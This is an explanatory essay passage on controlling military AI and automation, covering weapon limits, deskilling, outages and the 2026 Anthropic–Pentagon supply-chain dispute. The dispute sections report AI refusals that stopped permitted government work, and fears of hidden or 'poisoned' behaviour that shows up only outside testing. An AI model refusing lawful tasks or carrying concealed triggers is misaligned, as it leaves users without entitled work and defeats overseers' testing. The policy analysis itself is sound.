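| Self-termination | The weapon disarms, lands or destroys itself when another limit expires or it detects a fault | The mechanism fails, or the wreck falls on somebody |

A time limit is the simplest of these to enforce, because a clock works without an outside signal. A drone flying at 100 km/h for 30 minutes could end up anywhere within 50 km of its starting point, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. Limiting the flight to five minutes reduces that area by a factor of 36, to about 220 square kilometres. It also leaves less time for the area to change after the operator last looked at it.

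The limits work best in combination. Restricting a weapon to attacking tanks is a weak safeguard in a town where both armies have tanks, but a much stronger one if the weapon is also confined to a few square kilometres behind enemy lines for the next ten minutes. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended restricting autonomous weapons in roughly this way, by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. It also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time, which jamming prevents.

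Limits of this kind give people control only if the weapon stays within them. The Fire Scout helicopter did not follow its instruction to return to base. Engineers can reduce the risk by putting a limit in a separate, simpler device, such as a timer that cuts power to the warhead whatever the main software does. That device is far easier to test than the software that chooses targets. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Once a weapon has been launched without a communications link, that confidence has to come from tests and from the limits.

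### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted to rule out weapons whose operators have only a nominal role. Someone who presses a button whenever a computer signals a target, without knowing what the target is, is in the loop but has no meaningful control.

Later writers tried to define the phrase more precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre proposed three elements: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that people can control it effectively. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven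 proposed two conditions: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands it and accepts moral responsibility for it. Neither account requires a person to operate the system manually.

The phrase has critics on several sides. Hepworth and colleagues object that direct control needs a continuous link. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the US defence department's policy asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Britain's for "appropriate human oversight". There is a good argument for speaking of judgement, because an operator can have plenty of control and still judge badly, for example by steering a missile into the wrong building. A captain who fires a homing missile at a warship in empty sea may have judged well, even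 though nobody can steer it afterwards.

Campaigners answer that "appropriate" lets each state decide how little judgement is enough. Many of them want a ban, and so does the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. But the campaigners' own term, "meaningful human control", has a similar defect, because a government could accept it in a treaty and then claim that a decision made hours before the attack was meaningful.

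People can sometimes control a weapon they cannot steer by choosing its target before launch. They control artillery shells this way, and they did the same with early Tomahawk missiles, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note found their way by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Few would call that control meaningless. The same reasoning can cover an autonomous weapon if its users know what it may meet and little can change before it strikes. A weapon that hunts warships for ten minutes in waters closed to other traffic could meet these conditions. One that spends a day looking for military trucks near a town could not, because its users cannot know at launch who will be on the road hours later. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and they cannot recall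 a weapon that has no communications link.

The relevant time starts at the last good look at the target, which may come long before launch. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab did not need to choose their own target. Their flight was short compared with the time since a wall had separated the school from the base, which was about nine years.

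## What happens when the system fails and people can no longer do the task?

Switching off a faulty system prevents its next mistake but leaves its job undone. People then have to do the job another way, wait for a repair or go without. If none of these options is acceptable, being able to switch the system off is worth little, because commanders will be reluctant to do it.

### How reliance becomes dependence

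A force can become dependent on automation without anyone deciding that it should. It adopts a tool that works well, and several changes follow, each sensible on its own. People stop practising the older method. Managers cut the posts the tool has made unnecessary, which may have been their reason for buying it. The old equipment wears out and nobody replaces it. Planners then start to set tasks that can be done only at the tool's speed, and after that even a full staff with the old equipment could not keep up with the plan.

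The American targeting cell used software to do the work of more than 2,000 staff with about 20 people. If the software failed, those 20 could do roughly 1% of that work by the old methods, and less if they had never learned them.

Some of these changes are much easier to reverse than others. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars and restored the subject about 15 years later, according to Hagerott's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*. A college can restart a course fairly quickly once it decides to, but rebuilding equipment takes longer. Britain has committed to eLoran, a network of ground transmitters that ships can use when satellite navigation fails, but IFSMA, a federation of shipmasters' associations, says it will not be fully operational until 2030.

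### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why the people who supervise an automated process are badly placed to take it over. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, who must watch the machine and take over when something happens that it cannot handle.

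Even highly motivated people can watch a display where little happens for only about half an hour before their attention fails. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Taking over is harder still because manual skill deteriorates without use. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections are making the process swing. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that feel, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have time to do so. Operators also usually take over because something is wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than normal.

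A lack of manual skill can stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant are often its former manual operators. The people who replace them never learned to do the task by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because they fail too rarely to give anyone practice. If a system fails once every five years on average, only about one officer in three will see a failure during a two-year posting.

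Her argument applies best to tasks that somebody must take over within seconds or minutes. It applies less to a logistics staff with a week to spare, who can look up the old procedure. When a failure leaves only a few seconds to respond, she thought the response had to be automatic. If nobody could make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

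### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The ship had a new touch-screen navigation system, which the Navy expected to let as few as three sailors do the work on a bridge that could hold a dozen or more.

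Miller, Rose and colleagues reported in an investigation for ProPublica that the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted the system after months of false alarms. He ordered the steering into a backup manual mode that seemed to give him more direct control. That mode let one station take over the steering alone, whereas the normal mode required sailors at both stations to confirm a transfer. When Sanchez told two sailors to divide steering and speed between them, the steering went to the wrong station. The helmsman turned his wheel, saw no effect and called out that he had lost steering.

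The other sailor then tried to slow the ship. The controls for the two propeller shafts had become separated during the transfer, so only the left shaft slowed, and the ship swung left. It hit the tanker 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

The steering had never failed. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted by PassageMaker, pressing one emergency button would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, that the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control, and that the sailors on watch were acutely fatigued. The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times before. The petty officer responsible for training the crew on the system had received less than an hour of instruction himself.

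The Navy had never properly taught the crew to use this equipment, so this was not a case of skills fading. But the case closely fits Bainbridge's account of a takeover, because the crew had little time, did not know what state the ship's controls were in, and could not tell a fault from the effects of their own actions.

The accident also shows a risk of manual fallbacks. Sanchez had reasons to distrust the system, and his distrust led him to choose a mode with fewer safeguards. Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision* reported that the NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use its computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. The Navy separately decided to reinstall physical throttles, with the first due in summer 2020, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). These remedies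 are compatible because a ship can keep the software's safeguards and also have throttles whose position sailors can see.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

Direct evidence that AI erodes an expert's skill is scarce, and the best-known example comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 examinations done without the software, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The study was not randomised, so a change in the kind of patient or the season could explain some of the fall.

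A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of similar software. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after losing it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a real fall to about 23%, so both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill.

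The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for a prompt without losing the ability to spot a growth. A military force affected in the same way would perform worse in the first hours of an outage but could recover during a long one.

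For defence, the medical result is only a warning that experts' unaided performance may drop within months. It can't be used to estimate how fast military skills would decline. The doctors still examined patients every week and saw the same images with or without the software's markings. An intelligence analyst may go years without building a target file by hand, and may lose access to the underlying data along with the software, so military skills could fade further. However, armed forces are used to drilling for rare events, which hospitals have less time to do.

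### One faulty update

People may keep their skills and still lose the equipment they need to use them. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update to its security software that crashed their Windows computers. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. The damage was disproportionately large because the customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies.

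Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to check 2,232 American hospitals for disruptions and detected them at 759. Of the 1,098 services they found down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as access to records and medical scans. They could not tell from the internet scans how well staff coped, and they did not measure harm to patients.

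The CrowdStrike outage affected emergency call centres to different degrees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IT Outage from CrowdStrike's Update* (2024), staff in Phoenix and Portland could still answer 911 calls and recorded the details by hand. Police in Middletown, Ohio, could not receive 911 calls and had to publish other numbers. Taking details by hand is an easy skill to keep, but staff can use it only if calls still reach them.

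The outage also showed why repair needs people, because technicians could not fix the crashed machines over the internet and had to work on each one directly. If an agency had 2,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians who could each fix four an hour (invented figures), the repairs would take 25 hours of continuous work. If the agency had cut its technicians to five, the repairs would take more than four days.

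CrowdStrike's failure was an accident, and the company had good reason to help its customers recover. An enemy who got control of an update could choose when the systems failed and might make them harder to repair. Agencies that all use one company's AI model face a similar risk.

### Ships and brigades without satellites

Interference with satellite navigation is a more lasting problem because it has become routine in some waters. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. A British parliamentary committee heard that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* reported that the maritime intelligence company Windward counted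 an average of 5,131 incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of the year.

A receiver that has lost its signal usually shows the loss, but a spoofed one can keep displaying a precise but wrong position. Shaw (2025), in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*, observes that mariners find such a display compelling even when they suspect an error, and that ships have fewer independent electronic backups than aircraft. However, many aircraft systems use the same signal. A notice from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (2025) lists false terrain warnings, wrong positions for other aircraft and the loss of some landing approaches among the possible effects.

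Merchant ships can still reasonably fall back on older methods of navigation when satellite positioning fails. On 1 October, Britain's coastguard agency advised mariners to practise fixing their position by radar, by sight and by the stars. But these methods do not replace everything satellites provide. A British government assessment put the maritime cost of a seven-day outage at about £1.5 billion, of which £1.31 billion would fall on port operations, where better navigation at sea would help only in part.

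An army is in a worse position. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the committee that about 3,000 systems in a single brigade rely on space. Asked whether soldiers trained with maps and compasses would be an efficient and effective alternative, he replied, "No, is the simple answer". Soldiers can use a map to work out where the brigade is, but not to guide a missile or synchronise a radio network's clocks.

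### Has the pursuit of speed weakened national resilience?

Hagerott, a former US Navy officer, thinks the United States brought this kind of weakness on itself. He traces it to the fighter pilot John Boyd, who taught that the side that observes, decides and acts faster will win. That was good advice for pilots whose aircraft were not networked. The armed services, and later government and industry, applied it to everything and replaced human skills with networked devices that an enemy can hack.

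His main point is that networked machines, unlike people, can all fail together. When Afghan soldiers turned on their American partners, the harm stayed local, but an enemy who subverted a drone fleet's software could turn the whole fleet against its operators at once. A state cannot count an opponent's cyber capabilities as it would battleships, so it may not learn that it has fallen behind until the attack comes. He wants the armed forces to slow the automation of human tasks, keep older stand-alone equipment and teach people to navigate, communicate and fight without networks. He accepts that missile defence has to be fast, and recalls using a key to cut the firing signal when the Aegis system on his ship acted independently.

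The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence for Hagerott's claim that machines fail together. His wider claim that resilience has fallen overall rests on examples, which he doesn't weigh against the accidents that automation has prevented. People also fail together more often than he allows. For example, the Patriot crews of 2003 had the same rote drills, and more than one crew accepted a wrong classification.

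The opposing view is that manual fallbacks often work badly and that the money would be better spent on the system. The McCain's backup mode and Tedman's answer both support the first claim. Tully and colleagues also cite research linking hospitals' procedures for computer outages to more medical errors.

The choice between spending money on a fallback and spending it on a more reliable system depends on how likely an outage is. Let *q* be the chance of an outage in a year, *D* the loss it causes when there is no fallback, and *m* the share of that loss that a fallback would prevent. The fallback saves *qmD* a year on average. If the same money could reduce the yearly chance of an outage by *h*, it would save *hD* a year on average. The fallback is the better purchase when *qm* is greater than *h*.

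| Invented values | Chance of outage (*q*) | Fallback prevents (*m*) | Saved by fallback | Chance after improving the system | Saved by improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 10% | 30% | 3% of *D* | 5% | 5% of *D* |
| War against a capable jammer | 80% | 30% | 24% of *D* | 70% | 10% of *D* |

A poor fallback can be worth having in a war even if it looks wasteful in peacetime, when officials set the budget. It would no longer be worth having if engineers found a cheap way to defeat jamming.

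### Two backups and one clock

Buying more backups helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a headquarters has two backup communications networks, and each is down 10% of the times staff need a backup. If the two fail independently, both will be down 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of those times.

Now suppose that both networks take their timing from one satellite receiver, which is out on 5% of those occasions. Each network is still out 10% of the time overall, so it must have a fault of its own on about 5.3% of the occasions when the receiver works. The headquarters loses both networks if

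- the receiver fails (5%), or
- the receiver works and both networks have faults of their own (0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.3%).

The total is about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent networks. Adding a third network that uses the same receiver lowers the total only to about 5.0%. Giving one of the two original networks its own equally reliable clock, independent of the satellites, lowers the total to 1%. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the receiver's past reliability is irrelevant, and both networks fail once any internal clocks drift too far.

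A ship's receiver may use the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS and the Chinese BeiDou. The Nautical Institute advises navigators to treat all four as one source, because they all have weak signals in shared frequency bands. Planners can look for similar overlaps among backups by tracing what each one needs, including power, passwords and the specialists who run it.

### What the remedies cost

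**Drills without the system** maintain skills and show how much of the task people can still do. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or using simulators where that is impractical. A crude simulator can teach a system's basic behavior, but training fast reactions requires a realistic, expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies as well as set responses. The main drawback is lost time. A headquarters that switches off its software for one working day a month gives up about 5% of the work it would have done with the software, and a force at war may be unwilling to do that.

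Using different suppliers and designs limits how much one fault can disable. CrowdStrike's bad update did not affect Linux or Mac computers, so an organisation with a mixture would have kept some machines running. The state has to pay for a second contract, second stocks of parts and more training, and the training is easy to neglect. Two of the sailors at the McCain's controls had come from a cruiser without the touch-screen system. One of them, who supervised the others, told investigators that colleagues had only briefly gone through it with him. Two suppliers may also depend on the same chip or cloud service, in which case one fault could disable both systems.

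A system can be designed to degrade gradually, losing some functions and keeping others. Hagerott's shipmates had a "Get-Home Box" that bypassed the advanced electronics and sent simple signals to the steering and auxiliary engines. Bainbridge warned that degradation can be too gradual, because an automatic control can compensate for a growing fault until it is too late for anyone to intervene. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A good design would degrade both gradually and obviously, by dropping to simpler modes in clear steps and announcing each one. Every extra mode costs money to build and test, and crews have to learn it. The McCain's crew, for example, were using a reduced mode whose dangers neither they nor the Navy fully understood.

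**Retaining staff** is the most expensive remedy, because automation often saves money by cutting staff. Retained staff also need regular work to stay competent. Keeping 2,000 people in reserve behind a cell of 20 would cancel most of the saving. It is cheaper to keep only enough people for the part of the task that must continue, perhaps to prepare 50 carefully checked targets a day instead of 1,000. The war plan then has to allow for the slower pace. Qatar had to improvise a reduced service like this when satellite navigation became unreliable in October 2025. It stopped all maritime navigation on 4 October, according to Freight News' *UKMTO warns of AIS jamming in Red Sea region*, and two days later let ships sail again, but only in daylight.

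## Who controls a system that the state buys from a company?

A state can lose the use of a working system if the company that made it withdraws it, changes it or forbids the state's intended use. How quickly this can happen depends on how the company keeps control of the system after delivery.

| Source of power | Can the supplier stop a system in use? | What it can do to the next version |
|---|---|---|
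| Hosting | Yes, at once, if the system runs on the supplier's computers | Replace it without the buyer's help |
| Updates | Yes, if they install themselves; no, if the buyer decides when to install them | Change almost anything |
| Licence terms | Not physically, though users may hesitate to break them | Tighten them when the contract comes up for renewal |
| Built-in refusals | Only for tasks that the maker ruled out before delivery | Add or remove refusals |
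| Knowledge and spare parts | Slowly, as faults go unrepaired | Decline to make one |

Built-in refusals are an unusual case because the maker decides on them in advance and they take effect in the field without further action on its part. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Anthropic's Claude was refusing some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to set up a suitable one.

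### What Anthropic could do to Claude

The Pentagon uses a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov. A 2026 dispute over its terms of use produced unusually detailed public evidence about a supplier's power, much of it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down. The model cannot be patched like ordinary software, so to change it Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they let it replace the old one.

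Anthropic's power over Claude was limited to licence terms that it could not enforce technically, any refusals it had trained into the model, and control over the next version. It had no power through hosting or automatic updates. If any outsider could have cut Claude off during an operation, it was presumably one of the companies running the servers.

### The dispute up to February 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. For two years officials did not treat these conditions as a danger. They gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

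That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for general AI tools, and asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the department needed a company that the first would label too dangerous to use.

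Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban on contractors had no basis in statute. Both men allowed up to six months for the change, so the Pentagon planned to keep using a supplier it had just declared a threat.

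### Two labels and two courts

Hegseth formalized the label on 3 March under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment and was also negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one in California and one in Washington, because each law has its own process for court review.

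The government's account of the danger changed as the cases went on. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do either to a deployed model, and the government did not rebut it. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. According to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, Anthropic's lawyers told the Washington court that the Pentagon had abandoned a false premise and looked for another.

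The second worry is more plausible than the first. The Pentagon tests each new model, but a general-purpose model may behave differently in testing than in use, and a hidden instruction could be hard to find. But any AI supplier could plant one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied on the claim that it could no longer trust this company.

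Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that a company openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

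The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law at issue covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges noted that such refusals had stopped government users' work more than once. They also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The California court had described that episode as a question from an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company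 did not object before the label was applied.

The two decisions are compatible on the definition of a supply-chain risk, because they apply laws with different wording. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. The decisions are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic was punished for its public criticism, while the Washington majority found that it was punished for refusing a contract term.

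For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The Washington ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

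If the ruling stands, it will affect companies well beyond AI. The National Law Review article points out that a company that can cut off its software when a customer does not pay could "deny" the government access, and that a company that can push updates could "manipulate" the product. Either company might now count as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could apply the label to any contractor that enforced terms officials disliked.

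### Who should decide what the system is for?

The government's best argument is about accountability, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a chief executive who forbids a lawful operation. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a pro-administration think tank that filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may decline the military's business but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

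Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either condition. A commander with ten minutes to act cannot rely much on a phone call to a supplier. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

The word "lawful" is a difficulty because, until a court or Congress intervenes, it tends to mean what the executive's own lawyers consider lawful. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a practice could be legal only because no legislator had thought of it. The Pentagon denied wanting to use Claude for either purpose, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If the denial was accurate, the two sides were arguing more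 about who would decide on future uses than about any planned operation.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models behave and fail. Aircraft makers similarly publish limits on speed and load without being seen as taking control of the air force. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from his knowledge of the models, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in operations. The company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause.

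This argument supports the condition on weapons better than the one on surveillance. A later model might pass a demanding test for use in a weapon, which would remove the reason for the restriction. But the better a model was at sifting through Americans' data, the more Anthropic would have to fear. The company did warn that Claude might collect more than its users intended, but its main objection was moral, and knowing the product gives it no special authority on that question. Like any seller, it is still free to refuse on moral grounds.

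Both arguments can be right. A government can decide what is lawful without being entitled to every product, and a company that declines a sale decides nothing for the state as long as the state can buy elsewhere. Hegseth said he could buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The government answered that ending its own contract would not deal with Claude in its contractors' products. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a clean break was reasonable when the alternative was a slow review of each system, while Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could handle subcontractors. How bitter such a dispute becomes depends a good deal on how long it takes to replace the product, and the Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to do so.

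### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI says the agreement permits all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is narrower than Anthropic's because existing policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The agreement also rules out domestic mass surveillance. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard a few days earlier.

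OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it operates. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Whether or not they work, a supplier that operates part of a running system has more technical power over it than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon had objected to a veto in Anthropic's contract, then accepted an arrangement that could, in principle, let another company shut the system off.

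### The American rule against off switches

Under NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, a supplier must be unable to switch off a system in service, make it work worse or change it significantly unless the government knows and agrees. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes this rule in an essay paired with one by Michael Horowitz (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

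The rule's effect depends largely on whether officials apply it to what companies are able to do or only to what they actually do. A promise in a contract would satisfy the narrower reading, but the stricter one would require the government to hold its own copy of the software, or at least to have some technical lock on the supplier's access. On the evidence in the California case, Claude Gov would have met even the stricter version before the rule existed. Refusals that a maker trains in before delivery seem to fall outside the rule, since they do not change a system already in use.

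The rule allows safety updates only after approval, which is sensible for most updates. Many customers would have avoided the 2024 CrowdStrike crash if they had tested the faulty update before it reached their computers. For an urgent fix, though, the wait may do more harm than the review prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in 500 is badly faulty and that a five-day review catches half of those. The review then prevents one failure per 1,000 updates. If the update closes a hole that an enemy has a 0.1% chance of exploiting on any given day, waiting five days adds about a 0.5% chance of an attack. If a failure and an attack are equally bad, the wait does five times as much harm, on average, as the review prevents. An agency could name officials in advance who can approve an urgent fix within an hour, and install it on a few machines first.

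Recalls are harder, because a company that discovers its classifier mistakes a common type of ambulance for a military truck can warn the agency but may not switch the classifier off. This restriction is reasonable, since troops in combat may be relying on the same software to spot an attack, and the company cannot see the battle. But officials who approved a system may be slow to admit that it is dangerous. The rule makes the government responsible for stopping the system, and it would be safer if the company had a deadline for reporting a serious fault and the agency had a deadline for deciding what to do about it.

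The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. This threatens a company's revenue but does not give the state a replacement for the product. An agency may keep such a supplier for up to a year when operations require it, which is a partial acknowledgment of this problem. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits if it loses the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

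A company that says "do not use this model to select targets" is setting a limit and also giving the state information about the model. If setting limits puts contracts at risk, suppliers have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. Agencies could reduce this effect by writing contracts that require suppliers to give written warnings about reliability, while leaving the commander to decide whether to use the model.

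### The F-35 in Europe

A government can sue a domestic supplier, pass a law against it or, in an emergency, compel it to deliver, but it can do none of this to a foreign company that its own government supports.

European buyers of the American F-35 fighter began to worry about their control of the aircraft in March 2025, when the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence-sharing with it for about a week. Rumours spread that Washington could disable the jets remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that there was any "kill switch", and no public evidence of one has appeared. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, nevertheless said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35.

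Nobody denies that the F-35 depends on outside support, though the dispute over a switch drew attention away from this. The aircraft needs spare parts from a shared international pool, American software updates, and mission data files that help it recognise the radars and missiles of a particular region. Most buyers rely on laboratories in the United States to produce these files. If this support stopped, the aircraft would still take off the next morning. But if a fleet of 50 then lost 2% of its remaining serviceable aircraft each day for lack of parts (an invented rate), about 27 would be left after a month, and their threat data would be going out of date.

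A buyer can gain time against this sort of pressure by stockpiling parts. It can also negotiate the right to install some of its own systems, as Israel did. Neither measure helps much if the supplier state is prepared to wait. A European ministry could copy the American rule against off switches into its contracts, but the clause would bind only the company, and the US government could still stop the exports.

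### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX, involves a much faster kind of dependence. Ukrainian forces have used it since the first weeks of the 2022 invasion to connect headquarters, artillery and drones. The company operates the network, so it can decide where terminals work and who can use them.

Musk has said that he refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In 2025 Reuters reported that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In early 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

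An interruption can matter even if nobody intends it. On 24 July 2025, an internal software failure took down the whole Starlink network for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front. SpaceX's control over the network has also helped Ukraine. Early in 2026, the company and the Ukrainian government began to block terminals that Ukraine had not registered, which cut off Russian units using smuggled ones.

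Crimea is a difficult case for both arguments in the Anthropic dispute. An elected government wanted to defend its country, and a businessman abroad decided that the risk of escalation was too great. He was also subject to another state's laws and had reasons to consider its interests. Ukraine could not remove or overrule him, and it had no comparable service to use instead.

### Several suppliers, open models or a system of one's own

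NSPM-11's main safeguard is to bring in several rival AI companies quickly, so that none becomes indispensable. As with backup networks, this works only if the suppliers would not all fail together. If three models run in one company's cloud, that company can cut off all three. AI companies may also reach the same view of which uses their products are unfit for. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though in a personal capacity. A second supplier is also of little use in a crisis if staff have never worked with its model and nobody has tested it for the task.

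Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A state can run and retrain its copy on its own computers, and the maker cannot withdraw or alter that copy. Claude Gov already gave the Pentagon a fixed copy that the maker could not withdraw or alter, but open weights also let the state change the model, including its refusals. The state then has to do the supplier's work, such as finding faults and training replacements. It also has to consider who made the model, since having the parameters does not reveal whether someone trained a hidden behaviour into them. The best open models have tended to be less capable than the best closed ones, which matters a great deal for finding flaws in an enemy's software but much less for translating intercepted messages.

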